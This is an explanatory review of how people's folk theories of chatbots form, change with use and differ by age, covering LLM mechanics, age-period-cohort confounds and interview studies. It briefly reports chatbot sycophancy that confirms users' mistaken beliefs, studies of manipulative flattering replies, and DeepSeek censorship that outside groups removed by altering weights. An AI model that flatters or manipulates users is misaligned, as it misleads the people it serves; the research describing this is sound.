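# How people's beliefs about chatbots change with use and differ by age

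## What folk theories of chatbots are and how their accuracy can be judged

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots of the 2020s, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Few users have studied how chatbots work, but they still have to decide what to ask, what to believe and what to keep to themselves. They therefore form their own explanations, such as that the chatbot looks answers up, learns from what they tell it, or wants them to like it. Researchers call these explanations folk theories. They want to know whether folk theories become more accurate as people use chatbots, and whether children, young adults and older adults hold different ones. The answers depend on what counts as accurate, and on whether a study can separate the effects of use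 from those of age, birth year and changes to the chatbots themselves.

A folk theory, more exactly, is an informal explanation that a non-specialist uses to make sense of how a system works and what it will do. Someone who thinks ChatGPT finds its answers on the web and rewords them has one. The idea predates chatbots by decades. Kempton (1986), in *Two theories of home heat control*, interviewed people about their thermostats and estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans thought of the thermostat as a kind of valve: turn it further up and the heat comes out faster. (It is a switch, which turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature.)

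Researchers have not settled on one definition of a folk theory. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) counted four in *The Algorithm and the User*, a discussion of how people understand social media feeds. All four concern informal knowledge, but one requires a causal explanation, while another includes any understanding people pick up outside formal teaching. The choice of definition affects which beliefs researchers count as theories. In the interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), four participants understood so little about how ChatGPT produces its replies that the researchers labelled their idea "ChatGPT is magic". This idea clearly qualifies as a folk theory under the looser definition but barely does under the causal one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, so experts such as engineers and policymakers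 can also hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge.

A mental model is the working picture that a person uses to predict what a system will do, and a folk theory is the part of it that the person can put into words. The distinction is useful, although researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, as Sanchez, Yun and colleagues note in their workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one chat window, so they would open a new chat when the old one got stuck on a flawed instruction. The belief they described to the interviewer is a folk theory. The habit of opening a new chat comes from the mental model, and a person can have that habit without ever stating the belief.

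The method researchers use affects what they find. They collect folk theories through interviews and open survey questions. Drawing can bring out vaguer ideas. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 21 people through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and Gemini, then had them sketch where their data had gone. In a prediction test, participants say only what the system will do next and don't have to explain anything. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method carries its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

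Mind attribution means crediting something with mental states. Researchers usually measure it as agency (planning, deciding) and experience (feeling, sensing). In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants took a flattering reply as the system's attempt to persuade them, which credits it with intention, a form of agency. A user who worries that a rude message has hurt the chatbot credits it with experience. Anthropomorphism is broader and covers any human trait, so a person who calls a chatbot "she" anthropomorphises it but may still think it has no mental states. According to the review *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people base these attributions on their own expectations as well as on the behaviour they observe. In the experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects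 What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), watching a video that presented the models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them.

Exposure is how much, how often and for how long a person has used a system. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every Sunday for three years has had longer but much lighter exposure than someone who talks to it for four hours a day for a month. A survey question about "experience with AI" may not distinguish between them. Many studies also rely on people's memory of their use. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, instead collected 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from their logs for December 2022 to January 2024, about 290 per student. Such logs record the amount and timing of use, but only for students willing to share them.

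### How a chatbot produces an answer

Judging a folk theory's accuracy requires a correct account to compare it with. Lin gives one for current chatbots, and its basic components are well documented.

Developers train a model on a very large body of text and, increasingly, on other material such as images. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This value is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The trained model is a lossy compression of patterns in the text rather than a store of documents, although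 models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially famous or boilerplate ones.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also use human feedback, where people judge which responses they prefer and training shifts the model towards responses of that kind. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The assistant's politeness is therefore part of the model itself, not a removable filter over a neutral machine, though companies may also put separate filters around the model.

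The model's weights stay fixed after training. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

The model works from its weights and its context window, which is the limited amount of text that the software passes to it, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. When a chatbot brings up a detail from last month's conversation, the product has usually stored that detail in a separate file or database and inserted it into the window. A user who says that a chatbot "learns from our chats" may therefore be right about the stored notes but wrong if they mean that the chats change the model's weights. The company may also keep logs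 of the chats and train a later model on them, which would make the belief about the weights true only of the later model.

Many products also connect the model to tools such as web search. The model outputs a request, the software runs it, and the results go into the context window. Lin reports that adding retrieved material to the prompt, without changing the model, improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent on FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge.

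### Mechanism, failure and mind

A person can be right or wrong about how a chatbot works, where it will fail, and whether it has a mind, and each of these beliefs needs a separate score.

Researchers can check beliefs about how chatbots work against the account above, but scoring even these beliefs as simply right or wrong is misleading. "Just autocomplete" fairly describes the aim of the first stage of training, but it leaves out everything that further training and tools add. Lin finds that each of six common misconceptions is also partly true. It is more sensible to give partial credit and ask what a person infers from a phrase like "just autocomplete".

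Predicting where a chatbot will fail is a different skill from knowing how it works. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes a good mental model as one that helps a user predict a system and understand its limits. People can do a fair amount of this even when they are wrong about the mechanism. Kempton judged that the valve theory of thermostats, though technically wrong, may serve people very well from day to day. Similarly, people who believe a chatbot remembers only the current chat may open a new one to get rid of the old conversation. This often works because a new chat does clear the context window, even if the product keeps notes elsewhere. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a well-read colleague who hates to admit ignorance will sensibly check its references, while a computer science student may explain next-token prediction perfectly and still hand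 in an essay with an invented citation. To measure this skill, researchers can show people a set of questions, ask which ones the chatbot will get right, and compare those predictions with its actual answers. The score applies only to that chatbot with those settings and tools.

Whether a chatbot has a mind is disputed, so people's beliefs about it cannot be checked against a settled answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats beliefs and desires as a combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and examines whether language models have both. On that approach the question is partly empirical, and the answer could be yes without any claim about feelings. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues instead that most people's dealings with language models rest on the false assumption that the model has mental states like a person's, and that the training data drive models to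 assert that they do. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers the character that the user talks to rather than the model, and describes a view on which the character's apparent mind exists in the mind of the user, who is keeping up a pretence. Lin accepts that models have substantial functional understanding, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have human-like understanding or consciousness.

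These writers disagree partly about facts and partly about what words like "belief" should mean, and data on users cannot settle either disagreement. If a survey found that 30 per cent of users credit ChatGPT with feelings, that would not show that those users are wrong. Researchers can measure whether the figure rises with use and how far it is from the views of a particular group of experts at a particular date. The second measure is useful, but it is not an error rate. Researchers can still assess some related beliefs. For example, inferring that a chatbot is sad because it said so is weak reasoning whatever the truth about machine minds, because training shapes what a model outputs about itself.

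Where beliefs about a chatbot can be marked right or wrong, the correct answers change as the product does. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not search the web or carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Later versions can do both. Somebody who said in early 2023 that ChatGPT's memory ended with the chat was right, but by 2025 researchers were recording the same belief as a misconception, so a person could become wrong without forgetting anything. The belief that a chatbot is a search engine has gone from mostly wrong to partly right. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021), a study of 25 social media users, describes how a theory that used to work starts to mislead once the platform changes, and how many changes are small, unexpected and hard to notice. Researchers who repeat a 2023 questionnaire in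 2026 therefore have to mark each set of answers against the product as it was that year.

### Age, birth year and year of measurement

Comparing age groups brings in a much older problem. People's answers may differ because of how old they are (an age effect), because of the year in which researchers ask them (a period effect) or because of the year of their birth (a cohort effect). For chatbots, period effects include every new version of the product. They can also come from the researchers, since a change in definitions or in the method of collecting data can produce one, as Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* notes. Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, a review of methods, sets out why the effects are so hard to pull apart. An identity ties them together:

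age = year of measurement − year of birth

Nobody can change one of these while holding the other two still.

Suppose that in a 2026 survey, an 8-year-old born in 2018 rates a chatbot's capacity for feeling 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than a 16-year-old born in 2010 does. Children may grow out of this belief at a rate of one point a year. Or their ratings may stay the same as they age, with each later birth year starting a point higher because those children encountered chatbots earlier in life. ChatGPT appeared when the younger child was about 4 and the older one about 12. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but surveying the younger child again in 2034, at age 16, would. The rating will have fallen by 8 points if children grow out of the belief, and will be unchanged if birth year explains the gap.

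Waiting until 2034 does not fully solve the researcher's problem, because new chatbots will also have come out during those eight years. To see what each comparison measures, let *a* be the change in the rating for each extra year of age, *p* the change for each later calendar year and *c* the change for each later birth year, and suppose that all three are constant.

| Comparison | What differs | What it gives, per year |
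|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds with 8-year-olds, both in 2026 | Age and birth year | *a* − *c* |
| The same children at 8 in 2026 and at 16 in 2034 | Age and year of measurement | *a* + *p* |
| 8-year-olds in 2026 with 8-year-olds in 2034 | Birth year and year of measurement | *p* + *c* |

The bottom row is the middle row minus the top one, so there are only two independent facts, too few to determine three unknowns. Bell calls the result a line of solutions, because adding any amount to *a* and *c* and subtracting the same amount from *p* leaves the data unchanged. For example, the data would be the same whether children's ratings fell a point a year because they were growing up (*a* = −1, with *p* and *c* at zero), or growing up had no effect, everyone's rating fell a point a year as chatbots became familiar, and each later birth year started a point higher.

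Statistical methods do not solve this problem. Bell argues that methods that appear to solve it contain hidden assumptions. Data that vary in age, year and birth year can reveal departures from the steady trends, so researchers could detect a jump in ratings at every age in the year that a company gave its chatbot a human voice. To estimate the trends themselves, researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, such as that birth year makes no difference, and defend it.

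A repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time, shows whether a population's beliefs have changed, but not whether any one person changed their mind. Results for chatbot users may also shift because the users of 2026 are a different group from the enthusiasts of early 2023. A panel study measures the same people several times, so it can separate change within a person from differences between people, and can check whether heavier use came before or after a change in belief. It still cannot separate the effects of getting older from the effects of changes over the same calendar years. Simon and Duggan (2025), writing about sleep research in *To advance sleep science, let's study change*, add that a panel needs at least three waves. With only two, researchers cannot determine the shape of a change, and they may mistake a statistical effect for a real change,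 because people who score unusually high the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time, even if nothing has happened to them.

Some researchers use an accelerated longitudinal design, which follows several birth cohorts at once. The *Chinese Color Nest Project*, a study of brain development, recommends this design as quicker and more practical than following one group throughout childhood. For example, a team could recruit children aged 8, 11 and 14 in 2026 and follow them until 2029, covering ages 8 to 17 in three years instead of nine. *The YOUth study*, which describes a Dutch project of this type, says researchers can estimate cohort effects in such data and adjust for them. But because of Bell's identity, the team could attribute a difference between 11-year-olds born in 2015 and measured in 2026 and 11-year-olds born in 2018 and measured in 2029 to birth year only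 if nothing else relevant had changed between the measurements. That assumption may be fair for brain growth, but it is a poor one for chatbots.

Exposure raises a similar difficulty. For someone who has kept using chatbots, years of use equal the year of measurement minus the year of starting. In a single survey, the people with the longest experience are therefore also the earliest adopters, who may have understood the technology better to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, which they cannot do with birth year.

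## Theories of why use might correct or entrench a mistaken belief

People who use a chatbot every day have many chances to discover that their folk theory of it is wrong. Psychologists have given reasons to expect that people will learn from this experience, and also reasons to expect that they will only grow surer of what they already believed. Most of these theories predate language-model chatbots and come from research on children learning about the earth, adults explaining how zippers work, students working at desktop computers and children playing with robots.

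### How use could correct a belief

Someone who believes that ChatGPT copies its answers from published sources will expect its references to exist. If they look for a book ChatGPT cited and no library has it, they have a reason to change their mind. Some developmental psychologists think children learn about other people's minds in a similar way. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010), a paper on how children think about robots, describes this view, called theory-theory. On this view, a child's understanding of mental states resembles a scientific theory that the child keeps refining as new information comes in.

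However, people can revise a mistaken belief without fully correcting it. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, argued that children start out believing the earth is flat and then try to reconcile this with adults telling them it is a sphere. Some children conclude that the earth is a hollow or flattened ball. Vosniadou and Brewer called these compromises synthetic models, and argued that children accept the spherical earth only once they have reinterpreted the assumptions behind the flat one. A chatbot user could compromise in a similar way. After finding the invented book, they might keep the mistaken belief that ChatGPT copies from sources and decide only that it sometimes picks a bad one.

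Later researchers doubted that children hold such models at all. *Is the world round or flat?* tested 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults by having them answer multiple-choice questions and choose among three-dimensional models, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. Some of the hollow-earth answers may therefore have resulted from how earlier researchers asked their questions. Children can also learn the earth's shape from teachers and books, whereas many chatbot users have few sources of information about chatbots besides the chatbot itself.

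Novelty also fades with use. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reviews studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy, believability and likability with each conversation. This loss of novelty should help correct beliefs that rest on excitement, such as the belief that the chatbot is a wonderful friend. But users can lose their excitement and still be just as wrong about where the chatbot's answers come from.

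### Errors that nobody notices

A chatbot's failure can correct a user's belief only if the user notices it, and chatbots write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier research that found people are largely sensitive to whether a model's answer is consistent and less so to whether it is correct. One of the paper's test questions was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, which they can. A reply that says yes but then mentions a complete ban on diving there contradicts itself and so gives the reader a reason for doubt, whereas a reply that wrongly says no because the site is protected is consistent and gives no such reason.

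Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *d* the chance that the user notices a wrong one. The user then notices an error in *e* × *d* of all answers, so over many answers the accuracy they experience tends towards

experienced accuracy = 1 − *e* × *d*

while the true accuracy is 1 − *e*. The table works this out for two invented cases, the second of them a better model whose errors are harder to spot.

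| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong (*e*) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of noticing an error (*d*) | 25% | 10% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Experienced accuracy | 95% | 99.5% |
| Overestimate of accuracy | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| True errors for each one noticed (1/*d*) | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of noticing no error in 100 answers | 0.6% | 61% |

The user of the first model underestimates its error rate by a factor of four, and the user of the better model by a factor of ten. The factor is always 1/*d* because the error rate, *e*, cancels out. The second user's estimate is closer in percentage points, which is what matters to someone who only wants a general idea of the model's quality. The ratio matters more to someone deciding whether to check a medicine dose, because they would underestimate the risk of skipping the check by a factor of ten. More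 use makes both users more confident in their estimates without making the estimates more accurate.

The calculation assumes that *e* and *d* stay constant, that the user counts every unnoticed error as a correct answer, and that they never mistake a correct answer for a wrong one or hear about errors from anyone else. The last row also assumes that errors are independent. Some of these assumptions are unrealistic. For example, a suspicious user may reject correct answers, which lowers the accuracy they experience. With the first model, they would have to reject nearly 19 per cent of the correct answers to estimate its accuracy at the true 80 per cent, and they would still be wrong about which answers to trust.

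The weakest assumption is that *d* stays constant. People may get better at spotting errors with practice, which experiments on over-reliance can measure, or they may check less as they grow more confident. A user can avoid the problem by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers. In a sample of 100, they should find about 20 errors from the first model or 5 from the better one.

### The feeling of understanding

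People who think they already know how something works have little reason to look for mistakes in their theory. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil showed that people often overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

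One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. If so, frequent use of a chatbot, which makes people better at operating it, could also make them feel that they understand its mechanism when they have learned nothing about it.

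Explanations can have the same effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read an AI system's explanations felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they showed people one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Viewers rated their confidence in their own judgements about the models' mental capacities at 4.95 out of 7 on average, against 4.47 among people who saw no video. The three videos gave quite different messages, so they can't all have made viewers' judgements more accurate.

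Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, cast doubt on the usual reading of Rozenblit and Keil's result, that explaining a device exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. In their first experiment, with 240 people, trying to explain one device also lowered participants' ratings of their understanding of other devices. In the second, with 327, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell, by about half as much. A third experiment, which added snow, earthquakes and trade with China, gave much the same pattern. Part of the fall therefore comes from rating oneself twice, and the rest may be a general loss of confidence. People may still overrate their understanding, but if chatbot users rate their understanding lower after trying to explain ChatGPT, that does not show that their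 theory of it is wrong.

### Treating machines as people

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed in the 1990s that people respond socially to computers out of habit. Under their theory, Computers Are Social Actors, social signals such as praise set off an automatic social response because human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other people, behaved socially. They expected everyone to respond this way, however experienced with computers.

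In their best-known experiment, published in 1994, Nass and colleagues had a computer teach students 20 facts about American culture, test them and praise its own teaching. The students then evaluated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those using the same machine rated it 5.6 on average on the researchers' index, compared with 4.5 for the others, as if they were being polite to it. Yet Severson and Carlson note that people who behave like this deny, when asked, that computers deserve such treatment. The theory thus predicts that social behaviour will persist through years of use, but it predicts much less about the folk theories that people put into words. The psychologist Herbert Clark proposed instead that people knowingly pretend the computer is a social partner, much as children pretend in a shared game.

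Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, while the original comparison had about ten in each group. Both groups gave the computer the same average rating, 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, use would correct the habit. But the participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data through the internet and been polite to both. The two experiments also studied different people, Stanford undergraduates in the early 1990s and participants at a Dutch university three decades later, so we can't tell from comparing them whether using computers changed anyone.

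The result may not carry over to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new and give stronger social signals than a desktop computer could. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. On that view, a long-time user may say "please" to ChatGPT out of a habit formed by using it, without taking it for a person.

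Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), name three factors that affect whether people anthropomorphise. People know far more about humans than about other agents, so they use that knowledge when it comes to mind and seems to fit. They also want to explain and predict an agent's behaviour, and they want company.

Use should affect the three factors differently. The first should weaken as people replace the human model with a better model of the machine. The second may not, because a chatbot remains hard to predict when it can answer the same question differently on different days. This factor could even make failures strengthen the mistaken belief, since people tend to see a mind in a device that malfunctions. A user whose chatbot repeatedly fails to follow an instruction may decide that it is stubborn. As for the third, a lonely person still has the same motive after a year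 of use, unless the loneliness has lifted.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews studies in which people who felt disconnected from others saw more thoughtfulness and sympathy in their pets, and people made to feel lonely reported more belief in agents such as God and angels. Reminding people of their social ties had the opposite effect. But *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* surveyed 217 adults and found that those with more social ties anthropomorphised more overall, mainly because they recalled doing so more as children. Lonelier people anthropomorphised more in the present. The theory may apply only to feeling lonely, which is different from having few social ties.

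### When the belief changes the replies

A user's belief about a chatbot can affect what they type, and therefore how the chatbot replies, so the replies may seem to confirm the belief. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They randomly assigned 310 people to hear one of three descriptions of a mental health chatbot. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one group was told that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, another that it had been trained to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nicely to sell a service. Half of each group then talked to GPT-3 and half to ELIZA, for up to about 30 minutes.

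MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of the group expecting a caring chatbot believed afterwards that it was caring, and 79 per cent of the neutral group accepted the neutral description. Only 44 per cent of the third group believed the warning they were given. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that 24 per cent saw the chatbot as malicious. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice more highly.

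People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly in turn. The reverse happened with people who expected manipulation, and the gap in tone widened as the conversations went on. MIT News reports weaker effects with ELIZA, and Scientific American reports none. Either result fits this feedback explanation, because a program that follows simple fixed rules can do little to match a user's mood. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the feedback would continue for weeks or fade as the novelty wore off. It also gives some support to the theory that use corrects mistaken beliefs, since most people who heard the warning had dropped it, or never accepted it, by the end of one conversation.

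Descriptions still affect beliefs about much newer models, as Chen and colleagues showed with their companion video. In November 2024, its viewers rated language models' mental capacities at 2.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference is modest, but the video lasted under five minutes. Viewers gave higher ratings for emotional and cognitive capacities but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. A second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, gave the same result.

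Current chatbots may reinforce beliefs more directly, by agreeing with them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that match their own views, whether or not those views are accurate, and links this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. It proposes that user and chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs turn by turn. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tests part of this idea with a puzzle in which people look for the rule behind sets of numbers. Unmodified chatbots had the same effect as chatbots instructed to confirm the person's guess. For example, if the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers", a chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12. This fits both the rule and the guess, so the person becomes more confident without learning that the guess is too narrow.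 Seeing 3, 7, 8 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

The puzzle was about numbers, so applying its result to beliefs about chatbots is an extrapolation. But a user who asks "You learn from everything I tell you, don't you?" could plausibly come away thinking their theory had been confirmed.

### Neither living thing nor mere object

Children often say that a robot or voice assistant is not alive but can think or have feelings. Peter Kahn and colleagues question whether such beliefs are mistaken. In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), they propose that these machines may belong to a new ontological category, or basic kind of thing, like "animal" or "artefact". A child who thinks this way sees the machine as one unified kind of being, neither living nor a mere object.

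*Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations* (Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg, 2022) gives two interpretations of the children's answers. The traditional interpretation is that the answers contradict each other, and that the contradiction will disappear as the children grow up and learn the truth about machines. Under the new hypothesis, the answers would be a stable pattern rather than a mistake, and these children may keep it as adults.

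Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs. Children's answers must combine traits of living and non-living things, and the children must mean what they say rather than be pretending. They should see robots as working like people or animals in some respects while being built differently. The pattern must last as children get older, and it should be stronger in later generations, who grow up with more capable machines. Severson and Carlson find some early support for persistence in a 1995 study, in which 5-year-olds said robots have no brain, while 7- and 11-year-olds said a robot has one, though not quite like a human's.

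Pretence is hard to rule out as an explanation for children's answers about robots, because about two-thirds of children aged 3 to 7 engage in imaginary play. Severson and Carlson doubt that it explains most of these answers, because a robot comes with its character built in, whereas a child decides who a doll is. But they accept that a child who helps to build or control a robot might pretend with it more freely. This could matter for chatbots, since anyone can tell a chatbot what character to play.

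Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, accepts that robots are hard to classify as animate or inanimate, but argues that people had the same difficulty with plants, germs and spirits long before robots existed. If the boundary has always been unclear, children can place a chatbot somewhere between the two without inventing a new category. Weisman allows that robots may be hard to classify in an unusual way, because people seem to treat them as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, while a ghost or a virus may be neither.

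The prediction about generations is hard to test because the effect of birth year is difficult to separate from those of age and year of measurement. Festerling and colleagues therefore look for a related pattern within one generation. If growing up with voice assistants changes how children classify things, children with more exposure to them should answer differently from otherwise similar children with less. A negative result would not fully rule out this effect, because children without a voice assistant at home still hear about them from friends and see them on television.

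Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, their hypothesis applies only to beliefs about what kind of thing a machine is. A child who thinks a voice assistant keeps no record of what people say to it is still wrong if the device stores a history of it.

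## Interviews and focus groups on how adults explain chatbots

Researchers have mostly studied adults' beliefs about chatbots by asking them. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople tried to explain chatbots whose workings they could not inspect. The participants' theories concerned where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what users can expect from it.

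People built these theories from terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", from their own experiences with chatbots, and from comparisons with familiar objects. Any of these can mislead. Someone who knows only the phrase "machine learning" could reasonably think that a chatbot learns from them as they type. Using a chatbot doesn't show how it works, since a correct answer reads the same whether the software found it on a web page or the model produced it from its weights alone. A comparison can suggest features that the chatbot lacks. For example, someone who compares a chatbot to a library might expect it to give everyone the same answer to the same question, but its answers can differ. Li and colleagues found that these theories also shaped people's strategies for using chatbots, so a mistaken theory can have practical effects.

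### Five common theories

Five explanations come up repeatedly when researchers ask adults how chatbots work. The table compares each with how ChatGPT worked in November 2022 and how later products work.

| Theory | ChatGPT at launch | Chatbots with web search, memory or other tools |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the web | False | Partly true: the software can run a search, but the model still writes the answer |
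| It looks up stored answers | Mostly false, though it could reproduce some famous passages | Partly true: the software can fetch documents, which the model uses to write a new answer |
| It follows rules or a script | Mostly false, apart from the company's instructions and filters | Much the same |
| It learns from each chat | True only within a conversation, unless the company later trained a model on the chat | Partly true: the product can save notes and reuse them, but the weights stay fixed |
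| It has a mind like a person's | Disputed | Disputed |

Web search has made the first theory more accurate, but not necessarily safer to rely on. *Where Information Comes From*, by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week. Some Indian interviewees believed that chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube", which is roughly right for a chatbot with web search. But interviewees in both countries also tended to treat links to sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few checked them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Links don't prove that an answer is accurate, because a model can misreport a page even when the software has put that page in its context window.

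Other users are warier. Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, found that not all of their 14 participants trusted what ChatGPT produced. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 regular users search tasks on chatbots built with GPT-4. The participants worried about the chatbots' limitations, including some imagined ones, and tried to compensate by also using ordinary web search.

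*How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. The most common belief, held by 45 per cent, was that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28 per cent chose the answer that the analysis counts as correct, that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. A further 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes each answer. Someone who had seen a chatbot consult a company's documents might reasonably have chosen the database, but they would still be wrong that it looks up an "exact answer".

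Many of Degachi and colleagues' participants had only an abstract idea of how the chatbots worked, and some pictured the source of the answers as both an unstructured mass of text and a structured database. The researchers call these notions contradictory, but the participants may have been closer to the truth than they could explain, because the chatbots in the study did combine two sources, the mass of text the model had trained on and web pages the software fetched.

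Lin finds traces of the stored-answers theory in academic publishers' policies on AI. SAGE, for example, warns that language models could reproduce large chunks of existing text. This does happen, but Lin argues that the warning underemphasizes more common failures, such as paraphrasing an argument or a method without credit.

The theory that talking machines follow rules written by programmers was once correct. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* that smart speakers before language models could carry out a command only if it matched one of a finite set of templates. Someone who learned about talking machines from such a speaker may have had an accurate theory that later went out of date. This could be why older people in the Searchlight survey tended to think that programmers had written the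 rules for how chatbots write, though a single survey can't separate the effects of age and birth year.

Rules still control parts of some products. Lin describes filters in the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, that interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who blames a rule for a reply that vanishes halfway through is probably right. But the developers also trained the model to avoid these subjects, and independent groups had to alter its weights to get direct answers. A user often can't tell from the screen alone whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

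Everyday use can seem to confirm that a chatbot learns from each chat. CNTI's interviewees were forgiving of wrong answers and gently told the chatbot to correct them. This can work within one conversation, so a user could conclude that the chatbot has permanently learned the right answer, but the next user may get the same mistake. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how the product reuses it, a more useful question than whether the chatbot "remembers".

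Many interviewees also talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". Some used these words only as shorthand, but CNTI found that interviewees often assumed a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. CNTI considers such words inaccurate because it believes chatbots do not reason, while Lin credits current models with multistep reasoning in some areas. The same remark could therefore count as a misconception in one study and a fair description in another. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, participants' explanations of manipulative replies also influenced whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

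### Chatbots linked to other services

People can understand how a chatbot writes its answers without knowing where their personal data go. Wang and colleagues examined what people understand about where their data go in a hotel-booking study. The 21 participants were aged 18 to 62 and had all used chatbots before. Gemini searched for rooms through Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia, a separate company. The participants' drawings and explanations revealed four mental models.

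| Mental model | Where the user thinks the data go | Held for Gemini by | What it could mean for privacy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which takes the lead and exchanges data with its parent company | 4 | Someone who trusts Google may still withhold details from Gemini |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the parent company, which deals with the booking service | 4 | Someone who trusts Google will probably trust Gemini, though they see the two as separate |
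| Representation | Straight to the parent company, because it and the chatbot are the same thing | 4 | The user treats giving data to Gemini as giving it to Google |
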